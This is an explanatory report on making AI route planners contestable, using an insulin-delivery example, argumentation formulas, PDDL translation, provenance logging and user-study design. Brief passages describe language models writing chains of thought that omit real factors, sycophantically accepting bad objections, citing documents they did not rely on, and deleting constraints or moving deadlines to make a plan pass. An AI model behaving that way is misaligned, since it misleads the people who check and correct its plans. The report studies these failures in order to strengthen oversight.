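A contestable planner gives outsiders a way to change plans, and some outsiders will be mistaken or dishonest. In a Dung framework, a single false report defeats the bridge plan if the service admits it as an attack and has no argument against it. Requiring grounds for a challenge helps, but a challenger can fake a photograph or alter the time the phone recorded for it. The time the service received the photograph is harder to manipulate, but it shows only that the photograph existed by then, not that it is recent.

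Graded strengths limit the damage from one weak report but not from many. Suppose that the service gives an anonymous call a strength of 0.2. One call lowers the bridge from 0.6 to 0.48. Ten calls lower it to 0.06, because DF-QuAD multiplies their effects:

0.6 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

One person with ten telephone numbers could therefore close any road in the planner's model. Honest people can cause the same problem by passing on a rumour. One of the analysts who assessed CISpaces warned that colleagues may mistake one piece of information, reported in different ways, for several. If the provenance record shows that ten reports come from the same person or picture, the service can count them as one. Anonymous reports are hard to group this way, which is a good reason to give them little weight even when there are many.

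The amount of proof required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If the service wrongly treats the bridge as closed, the insulin takes longer but still arrives on time, whereas wrongly treating it as open sends the van to a barrier and makes the insulin late. It is therefore reasonable to act on fairly weak evidence of a bridge closure while the highway is available. But if someone also reports the highway as closed, accepting both reports would leave the clinic without insulin, so the second report should be checked by calling the road authority.

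A saboteur can also use this policy to work out which lies are likely to succeed. The service can limit the harm by immediately accepting a reported closure for today's delivery but requiring confirmation before it changes the map for everyone. It should lower its trust in people who repeatedly send false reports, though not to zero, because they may later report a real barrier. Leofante and colleagues point to research on detecting malicious behaviour in debates with several parties, but such methods would need testing on challenges to plans.

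### Deadlines and completed actions

The highway takes 70 minutes, so the van must leave the depot by 10:50 to arrive by noon. After 10:50, winning the argument about the bridge no longer produces a plan that meets the deadline. Suppose the barrier is 20 minutes from the depot and the van has to return to the depot to reach the highway.

| When the service accepts the challenge | What it can do | Arrival |
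|---|---|---|
| By 10:40, before departure | Send the van by the highway | 11:50 |
| 10:50, with the van waiting at the depot | Send it by the highway | 12:00 |
| 10:45, five minutes after the van left for the bridge | Turn it round | 12:00 |
| 11:00, with the van at the barrier | Turn it round and warn the clinic | 12:30 |

A dispatcher who is still unsure at 10:50 should send the van by the highway. That route meets the noon deadline whether or not the bridge is closed, so the service can settle the question after the van leaves. The choice is harder if a patient needs a dose at 11:30, because the van would then have to leave by 10:50 and take the bridge. In that case, the dispatcher should use the remaining minutes to find out whether the bridge is closed, for instance by calling the road authority.

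Corrections to the model can take longer, but they have deadlines too. If another van is due to cross the bridge at 14:00, the service should at least suspend the map entry before then. It can decide later whether to change its general rule about road data.

When the van has already left, the planner has to start from its current state. In the initial state at 11:00, the van is at the barrier with the insulin on board, so the new plan does not include loading. If the planner started again from the state at 10:30, it would route the van from a place it has already left. The service must also leave the record of completed steps unchanged, including the van's departure for the bridge at 10:40, and add that it accepted the resident's report only at 11:00.

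No new plan can get the insulin to the clinic by noon once the van has reached the barrier, but the service can tell the clinic to expect the insulin at 12:30 so staff can borrow a dose from a nearby pharmacy. If the resident's report reached the dispatcher before 10:40 and nobody read it, the service should also fix how it handles reports, since a better map would not have helped.

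## When the planner is a language model

A delivery service could use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, instead of a conventional planner. The dispatcher pastes in the map entry, the sensor reading and the depot record and asks for a plan. The model outputs a plan of a few sentences, in which the van loads the insulin and takes the bridge. The plan comes without a planning model, so there is no list of initial facts from which the resident could have "the bridge is open" removed, and no statement that a bridge must be open for the van to drive over it.

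The clinic can ask the model why it chose the bridge, but the model's fluent answer may not describe how it arrived at the plan. Many models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that such explanations can omit factors that influenced the answer. Newer models are not necessarily better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than its predecessor's. If the model chose the bridge because it usually recommends the shortest road, but writes that it relied on the map, an objection to the map would not address the real cause.

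The clinic could also type that the bridge is closed, and the model would probably switch to the highway. But *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model's output is partly random, so prompting does not guarantee the intended correction. The model may also accept a bad objection. Mirsky and colleagues mention sycophantic behaviour, in which a model agrees with its users when it should correct them. A contestable planner should change the plan in response to good objections but not bad ones, and a chat window does not guarantee either behaviour.

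Engineers have tried three ways of giving challengers something firmer to work with.

| Approach | What people can dispute | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a formal planning model, and a conventional planner uses it | The facts, actions and goals in the files | The files may misdescribe the situation |
| Software records the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls | The inputs | The record may not show which inputs mattered |
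| The model writes arguments, and a formula decides | The arguments and their scores | The model may omit an argument or score it badly |

### Translating the problem for a conventional planner

In the first approach, the language model translates a description in ordinary language into PDDL. A conventional planner then finds the plan, and a validator such as VAL can check it. A PDDL problem has two files. As *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the domain file defines the types of object, the statements that can be true of them, and the actions. The problem file lists the objects, initial facts and goals for one task. The resident can dispute a specific line in the problem file, and the service can use the argument schemes and replanning methods developed for conventional planners.

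Researchers differ in how much they let the model write. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six current models translate only the goals, which video game testers had written as informal descriptions of what they wanted to test. The models still failed occasionally, because the wording was ambiguous or the domain could not represent what the tester meant. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, the model writes a whole problem file for an existing domain.

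*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) has a model write both files. In one setting, the model writes them without a constraint, then edits them to include it. A dispatcher could add the street rule this way by typing it in English, whereas the compilations by Krarup and colleagues cover only fixed types of question.

Planning software catches some translation errors. If the model forgets to declare an object, uses a predicate inconsistently or leaves out an initial fact, the problem may become invalid or unsolvable, and the planner reports a failure. But a file can be valid PDDL and still describe the wrong problem. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), models did well on syntax in the Planetarium benchmark, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations had the right meaning. Planetarium dates from 2024, so current models probably do better.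 Errors of meaning still matter, because a validator takes the files as given and won't detect them.

In the delivery, translation errors could have these effects.

| Error | What the software notices | What happens to a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The file refers to a bridge that it never declared | The undeclared object | Nothing, since there is no plan until someone corrects the file |
| The file omits the fact that the highway is open | Nothing, because the bridge plan is valid | When the service removes the bridge, the planner finds no route at all |
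| The deadline is 24:00 instead of 12:00 | Nothing | A clinic that objects to a late delivery learns that it is on time |
| The action of driving does not require an open road | Nothing | The service marks the bridge as closed, and the planner chooses it again |

The last error is the worst for contestability because the resident can win the argument and the service can correct the fact, but the van still drives to the barrier. Before using a domain file, a service can look for such errors by removing one important fact at a time and checking that the plans that should depend on it fail. This takes one planning run per fact and would catch the missing precondition, but not the wrong deadline.

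Letting the model revise its own files creates another risk. When the software reports an error, *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* sends the message back to the model and asks for a correction. When a plan turns out to be wrong, *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) also prompts the model for new files that would solve the problem from the failed step onwards. That makes sense for a robot that finds a door locked, but in a disputed plan the easiest way to make a problem solvable may be to delete whatever makes it hard. If both roads were closed, the model could drop the requirement that a road be open, or move the deadline.

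The service should therefore let the model update facts but require a person to approve changes to actions, goals and rules. It should also keep the domain file from day to day, because if the model writes a new one every morning, the new file may lack a correction that someone won the day before.

The translation also needs a provenance record. If each line of the problem file links to the sentence it came from, the clinic can see that the model turned "by noon" into 24:00. Without the link, the clinic would know only that the deadline is wrong, and the service might blame the dispatcher who typed the request correctly.

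### Recording prompts, responses and tool calls

Many language models now work as agents. They call a tool, read the result and decide what to do next, so they form the plan while carrying it out. Unlike SHOP3, such an agent may have no preconditions to log, but the surrounding software can record the model's inputs and outputs. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV for this purpose, taking some of its terms from the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools and data.

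| New class | Class in PROV | In the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | Agent | The software agent that plans deliveries |
| AgentTool | Activity | One use of the tool that chooses a route |
| AIModelInvocation | Activity | One call to the language model |
| Prompt | Entity | The request, with the map entry, sensor reading and depot record |
| AIModel | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings |
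| ResponseData | Entity | The text that recommends the bridge |

PROV's own relations connect these classes. The model call used the prompt and the model, and it generated the response. The wasInformedBy relation links the tool's activity to the model call. The same graph includes ordinary steps, such as reading the traffic sensor, so people can follow an error from a bad reading through the model's decision to its consequences. To collect the data, a programmer adds one line to each tool and calls the model through a wrapper that saves the prompt, the response and the settings.

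Souza and colleagues demonstrate their system on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the results of several possible control settings, and a program scores them. The language model GPT-4o then chooses a setting. Each choice influences the next, and a part can have thousands of layers, so one mistake can affect many later ones.

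The demonstration consists of five example queries that trace a decision back to its first inputs, show the options and reasoning for a given layer, retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising decision, follow a decision's influence on later layers, and find where faulty data came from and what it affected. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the queries ran on a workflow that imitated the planned one. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. They did not measure how much the recording slows an agent or how often the queries lead to the true cause of an error.

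For the delivery, tracing the decision back would return the map entry, the sensor reading and the depot record, since all three were in the prompt. The graph does not show which of them the model needed. If we treated them all as necessary, the environment of the bridge plan would be

E(bridge plan) = {{map, sensor, depot record}}

With SHOP3's log, the recorded dependencies of the bridge plan were {{map, depot record}}. When a language model is the planner, the plan also seems to depend on the highway sensor, and each document that a dispatcher pastes into the prompt adds another false dependency.

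### Following an input and depending on it

Showing that an input influenced the plan requires finding out what the model would have done without it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent provenance, makes this point and defines nine relations in four families.

| Family | Relations | How to establish them | In the delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
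| Procedure | Use, generate, update | Usually by reading the log | The model call used the map entry |
| Content | Derive | By checking whether one text is a reworking of another | The sentence "the bridge is open" restates the map entry |
| Cause | Trigger, depend on | Usually by changing something and running the agent again | Without the map entry, the model would have chosen the highway |
| Evidence | Support, contradict, invalidate | By comparing contents; to invalidate, one also needs authority and dates | The photograph contradicts the map entry |

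PROV can express most of these relations, though some only in a weaker form. It cannot express support or contradiction, because these depend on the contents of two items, and PROV records only how the items came about. A challenger needs both kinds of information. For example, when the resident's photograph contradicts the map entry, the service can use argumentation to decide which is right. If it decides in favour of the photograph, it can then use PROV to record the entry as invalidated.

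The information that causes an agent's action can also differ from the information that supports it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a false item in an agent's memory that causes an action but supports nothing. Conversely, the photograph supports taking the highway even if it had no influence on the model's choice.

They also grade each recorded relation by whether the software logged it, a person or program inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it. Declared relations are the weakest, since a model may cite a passage it did not use, or use one it does not cite. The stated reasons for choosing the bridge therefore count as declared, even when *PROV-AGENT* stores them word for word.

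Suppose the service tests the role of the map by running the same request 20 times with each of three prompts. These results are invented.

| Map entry in the prompt | Runs that choose the bridge |
|---|---|
| The bridge is open | 18 of 20 |
| None | 17 of 20 |
| The bridge is closed | 1 of 20 |

The model responds to a reported closure, but it does not need the map to choose the bridge. It seems to treat roads as open unless told otherwise. (The difference between 18 and 17 is too small to mean anything.) The log could not have revealed this, because it would show only that the model received an entry saying the bridge was open. A challenger would therefore do better to present evidence of a closure than to show that the map is out of date, which would hardly affect this model.

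Removing one input at a time can miss the influence of inputs that provide the same information. If a navigation app also listed the bridge as open, the model might still choose the bridge when either source was removed and avoid it only when both were. Testing every combination of ten inputs takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the prompt, or 20,480 runs at 20 runs each. A service could realistically test every combination only for the inputs in dispute.

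Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that covers the complete chain of provenance. The descriptions of the recording systems they reviewed, including *PROV-AGENT*, mention no protection against someone altering the log later. Their survey started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so it may have missed some systems.

### The right plan for the wrong reason

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tests whether agents that reach the right result also rely on the right documents. Let G be the set of records that should govern a decision because they are authoritative, in force and applicable, and let C be the set of records the agent cites. The citations are sound if every cited record is in G (C ⊆ G). When the decision needs every record in G, the citations are complete if they include all of them (G ⊆ C).

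Suppose the model picks the highway and cites the traffic sensor and a notice about bridge repairs that ended last month. The choice should rest on the sensor and the resident's photograph. The route is right, but the citations are neither sound nor complete. If someone correctly objects that the repairs are finished, the service may wrongly send the van back to the bridge, because the recorded reasons don't mention the barrier.

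In the main experiment, Phi-4, a small language model, had to apply institutional policies in five scenarios, with three runs each. The 13 available records included drafts, expired waivers and rules from other fields. When the model retrieved documents and answered directly, it chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in 6 of them it cited records that did not apply, despite instructions to reject them.

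Salas compared this with the program MATRIX, which has the model judge which records apply and then links the accepted ones to the decision. All 15 runs were clean when this extra step ran only after the model flagged a need for it. When the step was mandatory, 13 were clean. In the other two, the model accepted an irrelevant exception, which MATRIX preserved just as it would a correct judgement.

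The six faulty runs came from the same two scenarios, so they are not six independent failures. The MATRIX versions also made more model calls, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the stored links from the benefit of an additional check. Even error-free citations do not prove that the cited records caused the decision.

In another test, a privacy rule was replaced after an agent had completed six tasks. In each of three runs, MATRIX used the stored links to follow the dependencies and repeated one task, while the comparison system repeated all six. Both systems ended up with current results.

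MATRIX can also block a decision when a required type of evidence is missing. This worked on cases that Salas had written, but failed on 30 sets of documents that AI agents prepared and reviewed separately. The rule blocked all 23 sets that the reviewers considered incomplete, but also the 7 they considered complete. A delivery service could make the same mistake by requiring a sensor reading for every road, which would stop deliveries to any village without sensors. The service should test such a requirement on cases chosen by someone other than the person who wrote it.

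### Arguments from the model, a verdict from a formula

Freedman and colleagues use a formula, rather than the language model, to make the final decision. In their argumentative language models, or ArgLLMs, the model writes arguments for and against a claim, and may add further arguments for and against those. It then gives each argument a base score. The DF-QuAD formula calculates the claim's strength, and the claim counts as true if its strength is above 0.5.

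The verdict follows from the arguments and scores alone, so they explain it faithfully, which a chain of thought may not. A user who adds an argument or changes a score can also calculate the effect. However, the explanation does not extend to the scores themselves. One published example is the claim that the astronomer Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument has a score of 0.85, the attacking one has 0.70, and the claim ends up with 0.75. If the claim had started from a neutral 0.5, the formula would have given

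0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575

The published result implies a starting score of about 0.71, so most of the verdict comes from the model's initial rating of the claim, which it outputs without a supporting argument.

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of true-or-false claims, adapted from question collections on common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medicine. ArgLLMs were about as accurate as direct prompting and chain of thought. Their advantage is that people can inspect and correct the decision.

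For the delivery, let the claim be that the van should take the bridge, with a starting score of 0.5. The model supports it with the early arrival at 11:20 (0.8) and attacks it with the age of the map (0.4):

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7

The clinic now adds the resident's photograph, with a strength of 0.9, as an attack on the argument about early arrival. That argument falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08, and the claim to

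0.5 − 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.08) = 0.34

The formula rejects the bridge, and nobody had to persuade the language model.

This works only if the argument graph represents the case fairly. Mirsky and colleagues note that formal guarantees depend on how accurate and complete the model's arguments are. The graph may also differ from one run to the next. *ArgRE* sets the model's temperature to 1.0 when looking for attacks between arguments, to make its output more varied. A service should therefore store the graph behind each plan and let people challenge that stored graph.

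In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose attaching to every argument a pointer to its source passage, so that users can spot an invented reason. If the model claimed that the depot closes at 11:00, for instance, the clinic could check the cited passage for that closing time. The proposal is for future systems, and they acknowledge that prototypes such as ArgLLMs have so far worked only in constrained settings.

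### Local and global contestability

The photograph changed only one decision. If a dispatcher asks about the same bridge an hour later, an ArgLLM writes new arguments, which don't include the photograph unless someone adds it again. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) call this local contestability, meaning that a challenge can correct the result for one case but doesn't change the reasoning behind other cases.

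A method is globally contestable if people can see faithfully how it works, and if a challenge in one case can change it so that it performs better in others. The improvement has to show on a measure chosen in advance. Dejl and colleagues developed a system called ArgEval to make this possible:

1. A language model reads policy documents and lists the available options, with links to the passages that mention them.
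2. For each option, it writes general arguments for and against, scores them, and states the conditions under which each applies.
3. When a case comes in, the model extracts the relevant facts from its description.
4. A program removes the arguments whose conditions are not met and calculates a strength for each option.

The first two steps happen once, and later cases reuse the results. For roads, ArgEval might include the general argument that information more than a day old is unreliable. If the clinic gets the service to raise that argument's score, the change affects every road whose information is that old.

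The test task was to recommend treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Dejl and colleagues took nine treatments from four clinical guidelines and created 360 fictional patients, one for each combination of four ages, three results of a tumour test, five levels of general fitness, three tumour locations and two sexes. This gave 3,240 pairs of patient and treatment. Rules developed with an oncologist's help labelled the treatment in each pair as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended.

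The table shows the share of scores that matched the labels for two openly available language models. The accepted ranges overlap, so a score of 0.4 matches both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended".

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| ArgLLMs, adapted to several options | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
| ArgEval, eight variants | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

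ArgEval had the best single result, but also by far the worst. A poor general argument affects every patient it applies to, so the design needs careful checking before use. ArgEval needs little computation per case, because the language model only has to extract facts. Even the variant that generated the most text produced less than half as much as the shortest run of asking the model directly.

To test global contestability, Dejl and colleagues took a variant that matched 80.1% of the labels and corrected its recommendations for one patient. The system had ranked a high dose of radiotherapy and surgery above a more suitable drug. They adjusted the scores of arguments about radiotherapy. They also clarified the descriptions of two facts so that the model would classify surgery as unsuitable for a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The match rate for all patients rose to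 87.8%, or about 250 more correct pairs.

This is good evidence that one challenge can improve many decisions, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose the variant and the patient, and they knew the right answers. A third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so a correction about that location was bound to matter. The clarified descriptions also work only if the language model interprets them correctly, whereas changing a score has a predictable effect.

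A mistaken correction would spread just as widely. If one angry customer got the service to give all traffic sensors a low score, every later plan that relies on a sensor would get worse. A service should therefore test global corrections on past cases, as it would test a new rule about road data.

### From single decisions to plans

ArgLLMs judge one claim at a time. ArgEval can compare many options, but it scores each separately, and its glioblastoma test left out combination treatments. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses the grounded extension for decisions by language models, and *ArgRE* deals with requirements. No one appears to have published a test of such a system on plans with several steps that depend on one another.

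Evaluating plans is harder than evaluating single options, because options that are good individually can combine into a bad plan. Suppose one argument supports leaving at 11:00, which gives the depot staff more time, and another supports taking the highway, which has more reliable data. If the van leaves at 11:00 and takes the bridge, it arrives in time, at 11:40. The highway is also fast enough if the van leaves by 10:50. But if the van leaves at 11:00 and takes the highway, the insulin reaches the clinic at 12:10, after the deadline. A system that scored each choice separately could accept both and miss the deadline. Scoring whole plans avoids this, but even ten steps with three options each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans.

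A more sensible design would leave the search to a conventional planner. The language model could translate the clinic's request into a problem file and propose arguments about the facts, goals and priorities in it. A formal semantics would determine which arguments are accepted. The planner would use only those and check the arrival time for the whole plan. All the parts exist, but the combination still needs testing, especially for translation errors.

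Some tasks are too open-ended for a planning model. An agent that organises a conference, for example, has to negotiate with hotels and respond to whatever the speakers want, and nobody could list all its actions in advance. Its operator can still require a written plan that gives the source of each important fact before the agent signs a contract or spends money. If a speaker then objects that the hotel has no step-free entrance, the operator can check the source and stop the booking while there is still time to choose another hotel.

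## Testing whether people can use it

To challenge a plan successfully, someone has to notice a fault, work out how to object, and get the service to accept the objection and change the plan. Researchers need experiments with participants, rather than proofs or running times, to find out whether people can do this. Most published experiments have measured other things, such as which questions people ask, how satisfied they are with the answers, or how fair they consider a procedure.

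### What people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, 15 people with no background in planning watched three animated plans and wrote down their questions. The animations showed a family crossing a river by boat, six packages being delivered by trucks and aeroplanes, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. Of the 168 questions, 151 (89.9%) were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common type, with 75 questions, was about why the plan included a particular action.

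This supports building tools that answer contrastive questions, as Krarup and colleagues did by planning again under a constraint. It is weaker evidence about challenges. For two of the three videos, the researchers told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan. They had also described each scenario in detail, so participants had no reason to doubt the facts, unlike someone who has just seen a barrier across a bridge.

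In the second study, 20 volunteers imagined they worked in the warehouse with the two robots and questioned the plan until they were satisfied or saw no point in continuing. All of them could request alternative plans. For ten of them, the program also highlighted the differences between the plans and their costs. This group gave the explanations a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 in the other group. It also asked more questions (5.1 on average, against 3.7) and took slightly longer (24.2 minutes, against 21.1).

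The result is less certain than it looks. The reported p-value is about one in ten million, which seems possible only if the test treated each questionnaire answer as an independent observation, even though every participant gave several. The study also compared two displays of the same method, so it cannot show whether asking for alternatives is better than having no such tool. The participants had no known fault to find. One participant wanted "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else", which a list of highlighted differences does not provide.

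### Feeling helped and planning better

A larger experiment measured the quality of people's plans as well as their opinions. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon. The family had 19 goals, each worth points, and too little time to achieve them all. Participants had 15 minutes to find the combination with the most points, and earned a bonus for coming close to the maximum of 27.

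One group of 65 people chose questions from a fixed menu and received answers written from templates. The other 66 could type their own questions or click on suggested ones. A language model translated these questions for a conventional program, which worked out the conflicts between goals. The language model then put the program's results into ordinary language.

The group with the language model rated its explanations as significantly more helpful. However, the group's best plans averaged 20.8 points, compared with 20.5 for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten people in the first group and nine in the second found the best possible plan. Helpfulness ratings alone would therefore favor the language model, despite little evidence that it improved people's plans.

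People who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. The conversation may have helped them, or more motivated participants may have both asked more questions and planned more carefully. In either case, participants were looking for a better plan within a correct planning model, so they did not have to discover errors in it.

The studies closest to fault-finding come from research on model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting the user's beliefs about the situation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a simulated robot's plan for moving around a building was valid and optimal. They could ask for details missing from their floor map, and the payment scheme discouraged wrong answers. Most judged correctly. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) reports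 that participants could also tell complete explanations from incomplete ones, which is useful when checking the reasons for a plan.

But judging correct plans well does not show that people can spot incorrect ones. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017), 27 participants judged plans for a mock rescue mission. The researchers warned them that plans might be incorrect, but none were, so a participant could have been right every time by accepting every plan as correct. Model reconciliation also assumes that the user's beliefs are the wrong ones. In the delivery example, a planner using it would try to convince the resident that the bridge is open.

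A brief search found no study in which people used argument-based explanations to find faults in a plan or schedule. Mahesar and Parsons did not include a user test even in their 2020 plans for future work. Čyras and colleagues call their explanations of schedules "cognitively tractable" because each one involves at most two arguments and the relation between them. That is a sensible reason to expect people to understand the explanations, but not a measurement of whether they do.

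*Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022) designed two user studies of staff-schedule explanations that do not use argumentation. Its hypotheses were that the program explains schedules faster than people do and that users find its explanations at least as satisfying. Both hypotheses could hold even if the schedules being explained were faulty.

### Perceived fairness

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested how being able to contest a decision affects people's opinion of it. The 267 participants read about a fictional person named Kim, whose loan application a bank had refused. The description varied in four ways: whether Kim received an explanation, whether a human checked uncertain decisions, whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, and whether Kim could contest the refusal. In some versions Kim could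 object and submit new information, and in others a different person would review the case.

Either form of contestability made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did. Explanations improved opinions of the information Kim received. Participants still doubted that Kim had much say. The averages below are on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Kim's options | Kim can express a view | Kim can influence the outcome |
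|---|---|---|
| No way to contest | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Have another person review the case | −0.65 | −1.30 |

These participants did not contest anything themselves. Reading that Kim could appeal was enough for them, and the study did not establish whether the refusal was a mistake. A company could therefore improve its image by offering an appeal that never succeeds. The title of a 2025 follow-up by Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, again refers to perceptions of fairness.

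A preliminary study with 58 people came a little closer to testing actual challenges. When asked what they would contest, 28 mentioned the factors behind the decision or their weights, and 10 mentioned the use of AI. Participants also chose the explanations that would best help someone contest the refusal, and the most popular combined each factor's influence with the changes that would have led to approval. People's expectations of what would help are useful for designing a tool, but the tool still has to be tested on a wrong decision.

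### A test with planted faults

In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Baier, Keane and colleagues discuss why such trials are difficult. Tests with people are expensive, and even experts may not know which decisions are good. For example, one move by the Go program AlphaGo looked like a mistake at first but later proved brilliant. Similarly, an assessor studying a service's real plans cannot be sure which are faulty, or how many faults everyone missed.

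A buyer or auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by planting faults. The seminar group proposed something related, a shared test suite called the xAI gym, with standard problems and data for which the right answers are known. For a delivery service, a test could work like this:

1. Copy the planner and its data to a separate system, so that no real van follows a faulty plan.
2. Plant one fault in each of some plans, covering every part of a plan that people may challenge. Keep a fault only if correcting it should change the plan.
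3. Give the challengers evidence that people in their position might have. For some of the sound plans, make it misleading, such as an old photograph of a barrier.
4. Assign the challengers at random to work either with the tools or with only the plan and an ordinary complaint form. Have the same staff handle the complaints from both groups.
5. Count the faults found, the justified reversals and the wrongful reversals, and record how long each challenge took.

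The check in step 2 matters because some errors are harmless. For example, a loading time of 25 minutes makes the highway plan late but not the bridge plan, so only the highway plan would be suitable for the test.

Without the misleading evidence in step 3, a service that accepted every objection would get a perfect score. The complaint form in step 4 provides the comparison that the studies of explanations often lack. If people do as well with a form and a helpful dispatcher, the service may not need an argumentation program.

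The challengers should be people who would use the system, such as dispatchers, clinic staff and local residents. Baier and colleagues list access to real users as an open problem for the field, but a buyer can usually reach them. The buyer should also write down the measures and the planned analysis before the test, a practice the seminar group recommends borrowing from psychology.

Short plans would make the test too easy. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Baier, Keane and colleagues point out that plans with hundreds or thousands of steps are hard to communicate. They also ask how a system should account for events that its model did not capture, and for changes of plan during execution. Some faults in the test should therefore appear only after planning, such as a bridge closing while the van is loading.

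### An invented trial of 100 plans

Suppose a buyer tests 100 plans, 20 of which have a planted fault. Challenges made with the tools lead the service to overturn 14 of the faulty plans and 2 of the sound ones.

| | Overturned | Left unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound plans | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

This gives three main measures:

faults corrected = 14 / 20 = 70%

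sound plans wrongly overturned = 2 / 80 = 2.5%

reversals that were right = 14 / 16 = 87.5%

A reversal should count as a correction only if the new plan no longer contains the planted fault. If someone objects to an old map when the real fault is the deadline, the service may reroute the van and still deliver too late. The buyer should separately count the faults the challengers identified. If they identified 18 and the service corrected 14, the tools helped people see faults, but four valid objections failed at a later stage.

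The overall figure of 70% can hide a complete failure with one kind of fault. Suppose the results break down like this.

| Part of the plan | Planted fault | Planted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The model lists a closed road as open | 4 | 4 |
| Action | The model allows too little time for loading | 4 | 3 |
| Goal | The deadline is 24:00 instead of 12:00 | 3 | 3 |
| Norm or preference | The street rule is missing | 3 | 2 |
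| Alternative | The model omits a courier who would arrive sooner | 3 | 0 |
| Way the plan was made | The planner loaded last week's road data instead of today's | 3 | 2 |

The service corrected none of the plans that lacked the courier, perhaps because the tools display only what is in the plan. A buyer who cares about alternatives should ask for something else.

Timing also affects the result. If three of the 14 corrections came after the van's last chance to change route, the service corrected only 11 of the 20 faults in time, or 55%. Two tools with the same number of corrections may differ greatly in how many come in time, because a detailed explanation takes longer to read.

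The 87.5% depends on how common faults are. In the trial, one plan in five was faulty. If only 2% of the service's real plans are faulty, 10,000 plans contain 200 faulty ones and 9,800 sound ones. At the same rates, the service would correctly overturn 140 plans and wrongly overturn 245:

140 / (140 + 245) ≈ 36%

Most reversals would then be mistakes, even though the system performs exactly as it did in the trial. In practice, people may challenge sound plans less often than they did in the test, where some of them had misleading evidence. Whether that many mistaken reversals are acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does, since a needless detour usually does less harm than a missed delivery.

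Twenty faulty plans are also too few for firm conclusions. A 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 20 runs from about 48% to 85%. Suppose the group with complaint forms got 9 of its 20 faulty plans corrected, or 45%. If the tools made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in five. With 100 faulty plans per group, the same percentages would be convincing. However, results for plans judged by the same person are not independent, so the buyer also needs enough challengers and an analysis that accounts for who judged which plan.

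Some plans in the "sound" group may contain faults that nobody planted. If a challenger finds one, the table would list a good correction as a wrongful reversal. An independent expert should therefore review both reversals of sound plans before anyone counts them as errors.

Once the test becomes known, suppliers may prepare for it. Baier and colleagues warn that people can come to treat an evaluation suite as a scoreboard, trying to maximise their score instead of learning about their methods. A buyer can reduce this risk by keeping the planted faults secret, using new ones each time, and comparing all the results instead of combining them into one score.

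### Auditing the records

An auditor who did not build the planner can test the records without recruiting participants. The auditor first uses the log alone, with no help from the developers, to list the sources behind each step of a plan. Then, on the test system, the auditor removes the facts from one source at a time and uses a validator to check whether the recorded plan is still valid. If the bridge plan fails without the map but the log does not list the map, the log is incomplete. The log is also wrong if it lists the highway sensor as necessary but the bridge plan remains valid without it.

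Next, the auditor deletes a source from the record and checks which steps the software flags. If the map is deleted from the bridge plan's record, the software should flag the drive and the delivery, but not the loading. A missing flag is more dangerous than an extra one, because the van may carry out a step that has lost its support. But software that flags every step is also of little use, since the dispatcher would still have to find the affected ones by hand.

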